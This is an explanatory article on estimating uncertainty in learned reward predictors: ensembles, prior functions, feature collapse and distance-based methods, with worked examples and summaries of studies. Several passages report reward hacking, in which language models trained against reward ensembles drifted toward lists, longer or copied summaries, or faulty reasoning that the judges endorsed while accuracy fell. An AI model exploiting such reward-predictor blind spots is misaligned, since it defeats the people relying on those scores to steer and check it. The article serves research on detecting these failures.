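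A prior function that takes a frozen backbone's features as input can't distinguish recordings with equal features, and neither can the heads, whatever the prior scale. The laboratory could feed the prior functions the raw images instead. That restores some disagreement, but the heads can't always cancel it. Suppose the laboratory has labels for two recordings with the same features, and one member's prior function adds 0.3 to the first and subtracts 0.3 from the second. The trainable head has to output the same number for both, so at least one label stays badly fitted. Other members misfit the labels differently, so the members keep disagreeing however many labels the expert provides. They would disagree even if the two recordings deserved the same reward and differed only in the lighting.

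Where the features do encode softness, a prior can express how much the reward might depend on it. The standard prior, like the random starting weights of unpenalised heads, gives evening light as much importance as squashing. A laboratory that knows squashing matters more can change this without any reward labels, and so decide in advance which kinds of novelty should trigger a warning. It could train a classifier to detect soft blocks from the features, then give the prior functions larger random weights along the direction the classifier uses and smaller ones along directions that track lighting.

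The prior also provides no information about the direction of the expert's preference. In the linear example, the weight on softness averages zero over many members, so squashing has no effect on the ensemble's mean score. The disagreement indicates that this may be wrong, but only a label can correct it. With few members, the average of the prior functions also adds random error to the mean score. As with resampling, taking the score from one extra, unperturbed head would avoid this error.

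### Novelty and error

As with unpenalised linear heads, disagreement here depends on how unfamiliar a recording's features are, not on the expert's scores, so critics can fairly object that the predicted reward for an unfamiliar recording may still be accurate. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) describes a similar effect in the epinet, an epistemic neural network with a frozen random part. The epinet's trainable part learns to counteract the frozen part, and does so best where training inputs were most common.

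In Bayesian terms, unfamiliarity equals expected error if the prior is right. Averaged over all the weights that the prior allows for softness, the squared error of the mean score is 1, which equals the variance of the members. But there is only one expert. If that expert doesn't care about squashing, the mean score has no error from softness on any of the 300 recordings, even though the members disagree by about 1. If the true weight is −3, the error is about 3 on all of them. Disagreement matches the error only on average over many possible experts, so it is somewhat useful for deciding what to label but much less useful for deciding how much to subtract from a predicted reward.

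Osband and colleagues distinguish their method from counting how often an agent has visited similar situations. A situation can look new even when the agent already knows what to do in it. If the reward is linear in $d$ features, covering the space to a precision of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^d$ observations, but learning the weights takes only about $d$. With ten features and a precision of one half, that is roughly 1,000 observations against 10. On the grid problems, a bonus based on exact visit counts did much worse than prior functions. Osband and colleagues think this may be due to how such bonuses spread over many time steps, so the result isn't direct evidence about error. The argument also assumes that the features suit the task, and a frozen backbone's features may not.

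The opposite failure, low uncertainty on familiar inputs where the model is wrong, is easier to demonstrate. In *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) trained networks of three sizes on 5,000 points from the curve $y=x+\sin(4x)+\sin(13x)$, with $x$ between −1 and 2. They compared dropout, plain ensembles, and prior functions with and without resampling. The largest network, with three hidden layers, fitted the curve, and all four methods gave low uncertainty inside the training range and high uncertainty outside it. The two smaller networks could not fit the curve everywhere, and none of the methods reflected their errors inside the training range. With so much data, the members converged on similar imperfect fits, and the prior functions made no difference because the labels outweighed them.

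When a network also predicted noise variance, that variance did reflect those errors, because it included the network's own misfit. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of estimate. Their data had no label noise, however, so they avoided the confusion between bias and noise that Jiménez and colleagues describe.

The laboratory probably won't have too many labels for its heads to fit, but a frozen backbone that doesn't separate squashed blocks from wooden ones imposes the same limit. Prior functions can't reveal the resulting errors. The laboratory can detect them with held-out labels if the heads' errors on familiar recordings are much larger than both their disagreement and the differences between the expert's repeated scores for the same recording.

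## Agreement and error far from the labelled episodes

Ensemble members trained on the same labels tend to extend the same trend beyond the labelled episodes. If the true reward stops following that trend, all the members are wrong in the same direction, and their disagreement reflects only differences in how steeply they extend it.

### A trend that reverses after the last label

Suppose the laboratory is training an assistant, and none of its 50 graded answers is longer than one page. Up to one page, the true reward equals the answer's length in pages. Beyond that, readers lose patience and the reward falls at the same rate:

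$$r^*(x)=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } 0\le x\le 1\\ 2-x & \text{if } x>1\end{cases}$$

Five ensemble members learn straight lines that start at zero, with slopes of 0.9, 0.95, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1. For a three-page answer, their predicted rewards average 3, with a disagreement of 0.24. The true reward is −1. The disagreement is three times what it was at one page, which gives some warning, but the error is 4, about 17 times the disagreement.

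| Pages | Mean score | True reward | Error | Disagreement | Error in probability | Disagreement in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 6 | −4 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.001 |

Straight lines are a fairly realistic model of how many neural networks extrapolate. These networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. This makes the network piecewise linear, so its output follows a straight line once the input has moved far enough in one direction.

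Subtracting a multiple $k$ of the disagreement doesn't help here, because no value of $k$ puts the best score at one page. The penalised score is $x(1-0.079k)$, which keeps rising with length if $k$ is below about 12.6. If $k$ is larger, the score falls from the start, so a blank page scores higher than a full one.

The last two columns apply when the labels are yes or no and a sigmoid turns each score into the probability of a yes. Disagreement between the probabilities then shrinks with distance from the labelled episodes, because every member becomes almost certain. If the average probability is $p$, a small difference $d$ between two scores becomes a difference of about $p(1-p)d$ between their probabilities. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is one half but 0.0025 when $p$ is 0.9975. Gleave and Irving measured disagreement between probabilities, so their measure could shrink this way.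 The laboratory can avoid the problem by measuring disagreement before the sigmoid or, with comparisons, on the differences between scores.

No calculation on the five scores could show that the reward turns at one page. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves the general result that adding a function to the true reward and subtracting it from every member's error leaves the scores unchanged. The members' predictions are therefore equally consistent with a reward that keeps rising and one that turns at one page. Telling the two apart requires outside information, such as a grade for a long answer.

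If that grade comes from a larger model, its mistakes look like error shared by all the members. Suppose the true shared error has a standard deviation of 0.1 across long answers, and the larger model's grades have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The measured shared error then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.01+0.09}\approx0.32$. A second grader solves this if its noise is independent of the first's. The laboratory measures the members' errors against each grader and takes the covariance of the two sets, which leaves only the true variance of 0.01. Two similar language models probably make some of the same mistakes, so a person and a model would be a safer pair.

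### Distance in inputs and distance in features

An episode's distance from the labelled episodes can be measured between inputs, by comparing the raw recordings (for example, pixel by pixel), or between features, by comparing the vectors that the backbone computes from the recordings. Heads on a frozen backbone receive only the features, so every head can give a very unusual recording an ordinary prediction if its features resemble those of labelled episodes.

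A pretrained backbone can bring different recordings together because its original task gave it no reason to keep them apart. If it learned to name the objects in photographs, giving a dented block and an intact one similar features would have helped it. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, use the term feature collapse for unfamiliar inputs that land among the features of familiar ones. A backbone $\phi$ avoids it if, for any two inputs,

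$$K_L\,d_I(\tau_A,\tau_B)\;\le\; d_F\bigl(\phi(\tau_A),\phi(\tau_B)\bigr)\;\le\; K_U\,d_I(\tau_A,\tau_B)$$

Here $d_I$ is the distance between inputs, $d_F$ is the distance between their features, and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart in feature space, and the upper bound stops tiny input changes from causing large feature changes.

Spectral normalization can encourage both by limiting how much a layer can stretch its input. It works with residual layers, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input $x$. If the correction never changes by more than a fraction $c$ of the change in $x$, the layer multiplies every distance by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$. With $c=0.5$, one layer keeps at least half of any distance, but ten layers guarantee only about a thousandth.

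Mukhoti and colleagues tested this with networks trained on handwritten digits, some of them ambiguous. The features of clothing photographs overlapped with those of digits in two older designs, but not in networks with spectral normalization and residual layers.

A laboratory that downloads its backbone can't add this constraint without retraining. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how much a change matters, because dimming the lights changes nearly every pixel and squashing a small block changes only a few.

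Being close to the training data in feature space doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied language models trained on comparisons with a setting, $\beta$, that controls how closely the model must stay to its starting behaviour. Across all the values tested, larger values of $\beta$ gave responses that were closer to the reward predictor's training data in feature space, but ensemble disagreement was higher. The paper suggests that the low diversity of the responses contributed to this result. The distance measure may also have contributed, because it compares each response with the average feature vector of the training examples, and a response can be close to that average but far from every example. The trends are in averages for each value of $\beta$, so they don't show how distance and disagreement are related across individual responses.

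### Five errors that reward predictors shared

Eisenstein and colleagues found that real reward predictors can make the same errors when they extrapolate. They trained language models to score well on either a single 770-million-parameter predictor or the average of five that had been pretrained separately. This training moved the models' outputs away from the labelled data, and the models developed five habits.

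| Task | What changed in the outputs | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | The share containing a list rose to roughly 50% | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled | Preferred summaries were slightly longer |
| Reddit summaries | The longest sequence of characters shared with the post doubled | Slight preference for copying |
| News summaries, trained for factual consistency | Length fell quickly | No comparisons of summaries |
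| News summaries, trained for factual consistency | Fewer summaries contained numbers | No comparisons of summaries |

The doubled length resembles the one-page example, in that a slight preference within the labelled range became a strong one outside it. The lists are harder to explain. They were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the labels provided no obvious basis for scoring them higher.

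The predictors may have been right that the short news summaries without numbers were consistent with the articles, because such summaries make fewer claims that could be false. If so, the error came from labels that covered only part of what readers want, rather than from bad extrapolation. Disagreement in an ensemble trained on those labels could not have revealed that error.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the habits to how ensembles estimate uncertainty. Ensembles do this well near the decision boundary, where a predictor rates two answers about equally, but they underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. Training a language model can then push its outputs into regions where all the predictors extrapolate wrongly in the same way. They suspect that dropout and epistemic neural networks have the same weakness, because these methods also don't measure distance from the training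 data.

This explanation is plausible but not directly tested. The published curves track the outputs rather than the members' disagreement about them, and they use the ensemble's plain average, so they don't show whether subtracting the disagreement would have restrained any of the habits. For lists, only three of the five members reached roughly 50%, so there may have been some disagreement to subtract. The comparison of pretraining seeds also showed that the predictors' rankings diverged as training went on, but members can disagree more and more about an answer's overall quality while all still favoring longer answers.

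*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar failure in a different kind of ensemble. The paper trained a language model on school mathematics problems, with several other models judging its solutions. Accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the judges' combined reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model had learned faulty patterns of reasoning that most judges endorsed. Using several judges made the reward smoother than using one but did not prevent the late collapse.

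### A pendulum outside its training range

Language-model experiments rarely give the true size of an error. Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, chose a problem where it is known exactly. A network receives simulated measurements of a pendulum and has to predict the gravitational acceleration

$$g=4\pi^2\frac{L}{T^2}$$

from the pendulum's length $L$, ten noisy measurements of its period $T$, and two irrelevant quantities, its mass and the angle of its swing. The 90,000 training examples had values of $g$ between 5 and 15 m/s² and lengths between 0.2 and 0.8 metres. Caldeira and Nord compared an ensemble of ten networks with dropout and with a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over its weights.

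One test used a longer pendulum and adjusted the period so that $g$ stayed within the training range. The table shows how far each method's prediction intervals were from covering the right share of the true values, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is the worst possible.

| Method | 0.2 to 0.8 m (training range) | 0.8 to 1.2 m | 1.2 to 1.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.035 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.067 |
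| Dropout | 0.019 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

At the longest lengths, every method underestimated its errors. The ensemble underestimated them only slightly, and at twice the longest training length its intervals were not much worse than within the training range. Those intervals include predicted measurement noise as well as disagreement, which may have helped. Dropout did worst because training had reduced its dropout rate to almost zero, so its repeated predictions were nearly identical.

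The other test raised $g$ itself above 15, and all three methods failed badly. Their predictions stayed near the top of the training range, although the networks had no built-in limit. If the true value is 20 and every member predicts about 15, the error is about 5 however closely they agree. The members also extrapolated alike in the one-page example, but there their predictions kept rising when they should have fallen.

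Disagreement still increased as inputs left the training range, so Caldeira and Nord think it could flag unfamiliar inputs. They recommend ensembles over the other two methods but warn against relying on the size of the estimate.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The best evidence for ensembles far from the training data comes from tests of whether they detect unfamiliar inputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that ensembles were more uncertain about unfamiliar images. They trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, on photographs of house numbers and tested them on everyday objects, and on dogs and tested them on other ImageNet pictures. In the first two tests, ensembles were much less likely than dropout to be confident about images from unseen classes. Adding members raised the uncertainty on letters much faster than adding dropout samples did. Eisenstein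 and colleagues nevertheless cite this work for the claim that ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from the training data.

The researchers measured the entropy of the average prediction, which is high when the average is spread over several classes. It can be high without any disagreement, for example if every member is torn between "3" and "8". They also measured disagreement itself, which was higher on letters that looked unlike digits and lowest on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. An input can therefore belong to a new class and still be close to the training inputs.

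The one-page example shows how these results are consistent with the pendulum's. In that example, disagreement is at most 0.08 on answers of up to one page and 0.24 at three pages. A threshold of 0.1 would separate all the labelled answers from all the three-page ones, so the ensemble would get a perfect score on a detection test while understating the error by a factor of 17. Testing a digit classifier on letters can only measure detection, because a letter has no correct digit. Caldeira and Nord knew the true value of $g$, so they could also measure the size of the error.

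### Ensembles compared with one better model

Even good detection might not be a special benefit of having several members. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. For a set of class probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_C$, they define uncertainty as $U=1-\sum_i p_i^2$, which is 0 when one class has all the probability. Then

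$$U(\text{average prediction})=\text{variance between members}+\text{average }U\text{ of the members}$$

Suppose two ensemble members assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 to a yes. Their individual uncertainties are 0.48 and 0.32, which average 0.40. Their average prediction, 0.7, has an uncertainty of 0.42. The 0.02 difference is the variance between the two predictions.

Abe and colleagues tested ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They compared the usual test images with shifted ones, such as photographs from another source or pictures with added blur or fog. Disagreement was higher on the shifted images. But when shifted and ordinary images left the individual members equally unsure, disagreement was almost the same on both. So the rise in disagreement added little information beyond a single network's own uncertainty.

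Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network of the same overall accuracy. Both did better than a single small network, largely on the same images. The correlation between the two sets of improvements was 0.81 on ordinary images and 0.76 on shifted ones. They conclude that disagreement indicates how much a larger model would improve a prediction. But a larger model trained on the same 50 short answers would still have no information about long ones.

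Part of the first result may come from arithmetic, because disagreement between probabilities contains the factor $p(1-p)$. Whatever the input, disagreement therefore tends to be large where each member's probability is near 1/2 and small where it is near 0 or 1. This can't be the whole explanation, because Abe and colleagues show that exact Bayesian inference gives more variance on unfamiliar inputs even after the same adjustment.

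The result carries over only partly to reward predictors. A member trained with squared loss on numerical scores outputs no estimate of its uncertainty, so disagreement isn't redundant there. Predictors trained on comparisons do output probabilities, but a probability near one half may mean only that the two answers are equally good. The shifts in these experiments were also fairly mild, since the pictures still showed classes the networks had learned. A new kind of object, or an answer three times as long as any labelled one, is a larger shift.

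### Estimators that use distance directly

If ensemble members can agree far from the labels, an alternative is to measure the distance from the labels directly. A Gaussian process does this by assuming that nearby inputs have similar rewards. Its length scale sets how far apart two inputs must be before their rewards are nearly unrelated. In the one-page example, suppose the length scale is half a page and the reward has a standard deviation of 1 before any labels. At three pages, the prediction returns to about 0 with a standard deviation of about 1, so the true reward of −1 is only about one standard deviation from the prediction.

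That success depends on the length scale. If it is five pages, the predicted reward keeps rising beyond one page and the uncertainty at three pages is much smaller. The labelled answers lie on a straight line, so tuning the length scale to fit them would probably favour the longer one. The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* does no better than the ensemble here. With length as its only feature, its uncertainty is proportional to length, just like the disagreement between ensemble members.

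Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, applied the idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters. Their predictor reads two answers together and estimates the difference in reward. It passes the final feature vector $z$ through fixed random cosines to get a new vector $\psi(z)$, and computes

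$$u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\psi(z)^{\top}\Sigma\,\psi(z)},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\tau I+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\psi(z_i)\psi(z_i)^{\top}$$

The sum runs over the training pairs, $p_i$ is the predicted probability for pair $i$, and $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are constants. Nearby feature vectors have similar $\psi$, so $u$ is low near the training pairs and higher away from them. The method needs one model and one pass per pair. It applies spectral normalization only in the model's last block, which can't restore differences that earlier layers have removed.

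Xu and colleagues trained on 6,766 human comparisons and tested on two benchmarks of unfamiliar answers, where $u$ was consistently higher than on the training and validation data. The relationship between $u$ and accuracy was real but weak. Their conference slides give rank correlations of −0.21 and −0.23. Because each pair is scored as either right or wrong, even a perfect separation of right from wrong would give only about −0.6 on the first benchmark and −0.8 on the second.

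Uncertainty was still useful for choosing which pairs to send to a much stronger language model. When Xu and colleagues sent the most uncertain 44% of pairs on the harder benchmark, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% when they sent the same number of random pairs. Some of the advantage may come from recognising topics rather than individual errors, since the predictor was close to guessing on mathematics and code, the subjects that improved most.

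Xu and colleagues did not test an ensemble, so their results don't show that distance finds errors that disagreement misses. Mukhoti and colleagues did make that comparison for images. Their own method fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and treats inputs in sparsely filled regions as uncertain. After training on CIFAR-10, they measured how often a random unfamiliar picture got a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one:

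| Uncertainty measure | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network's entropy | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| Gaussian process with spectral normalization | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| Density of features | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Disagreement of five networks | 97.2% | 91.3% | 90.9% |

Feature density matched the ensemble using only a single network, so it needs less compute, but it was barely better at detection. The Gaussian process, the same type of estimator that Xu and colleagues used, was slightly worse than the ensemble on all three.

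*RewardUQ* is the closest 2026 comparison for reward predictors, but it did not examine how the errors of its Bayesian linear head and its ensembles changed with distance from the labelled data. A brief search found no 2026 experiment that tested both kinds of estimator on the same unfamiliar episodes and compared their estimates with the true error.

A distance measure would probably have caught only some of the habits that Eisenstein and colleagues found. A summary twice the usual length may lie outside the labelled range, and the measure could flag it if the features encode length. Lists are harder to catch because about 8% of the labelled answers already contained one, so a single answer with a list is not unusual. Only the share of such answers changed. The laboratory could notice that change without an ensemble or labels by comparing how often each format appears before and after training.
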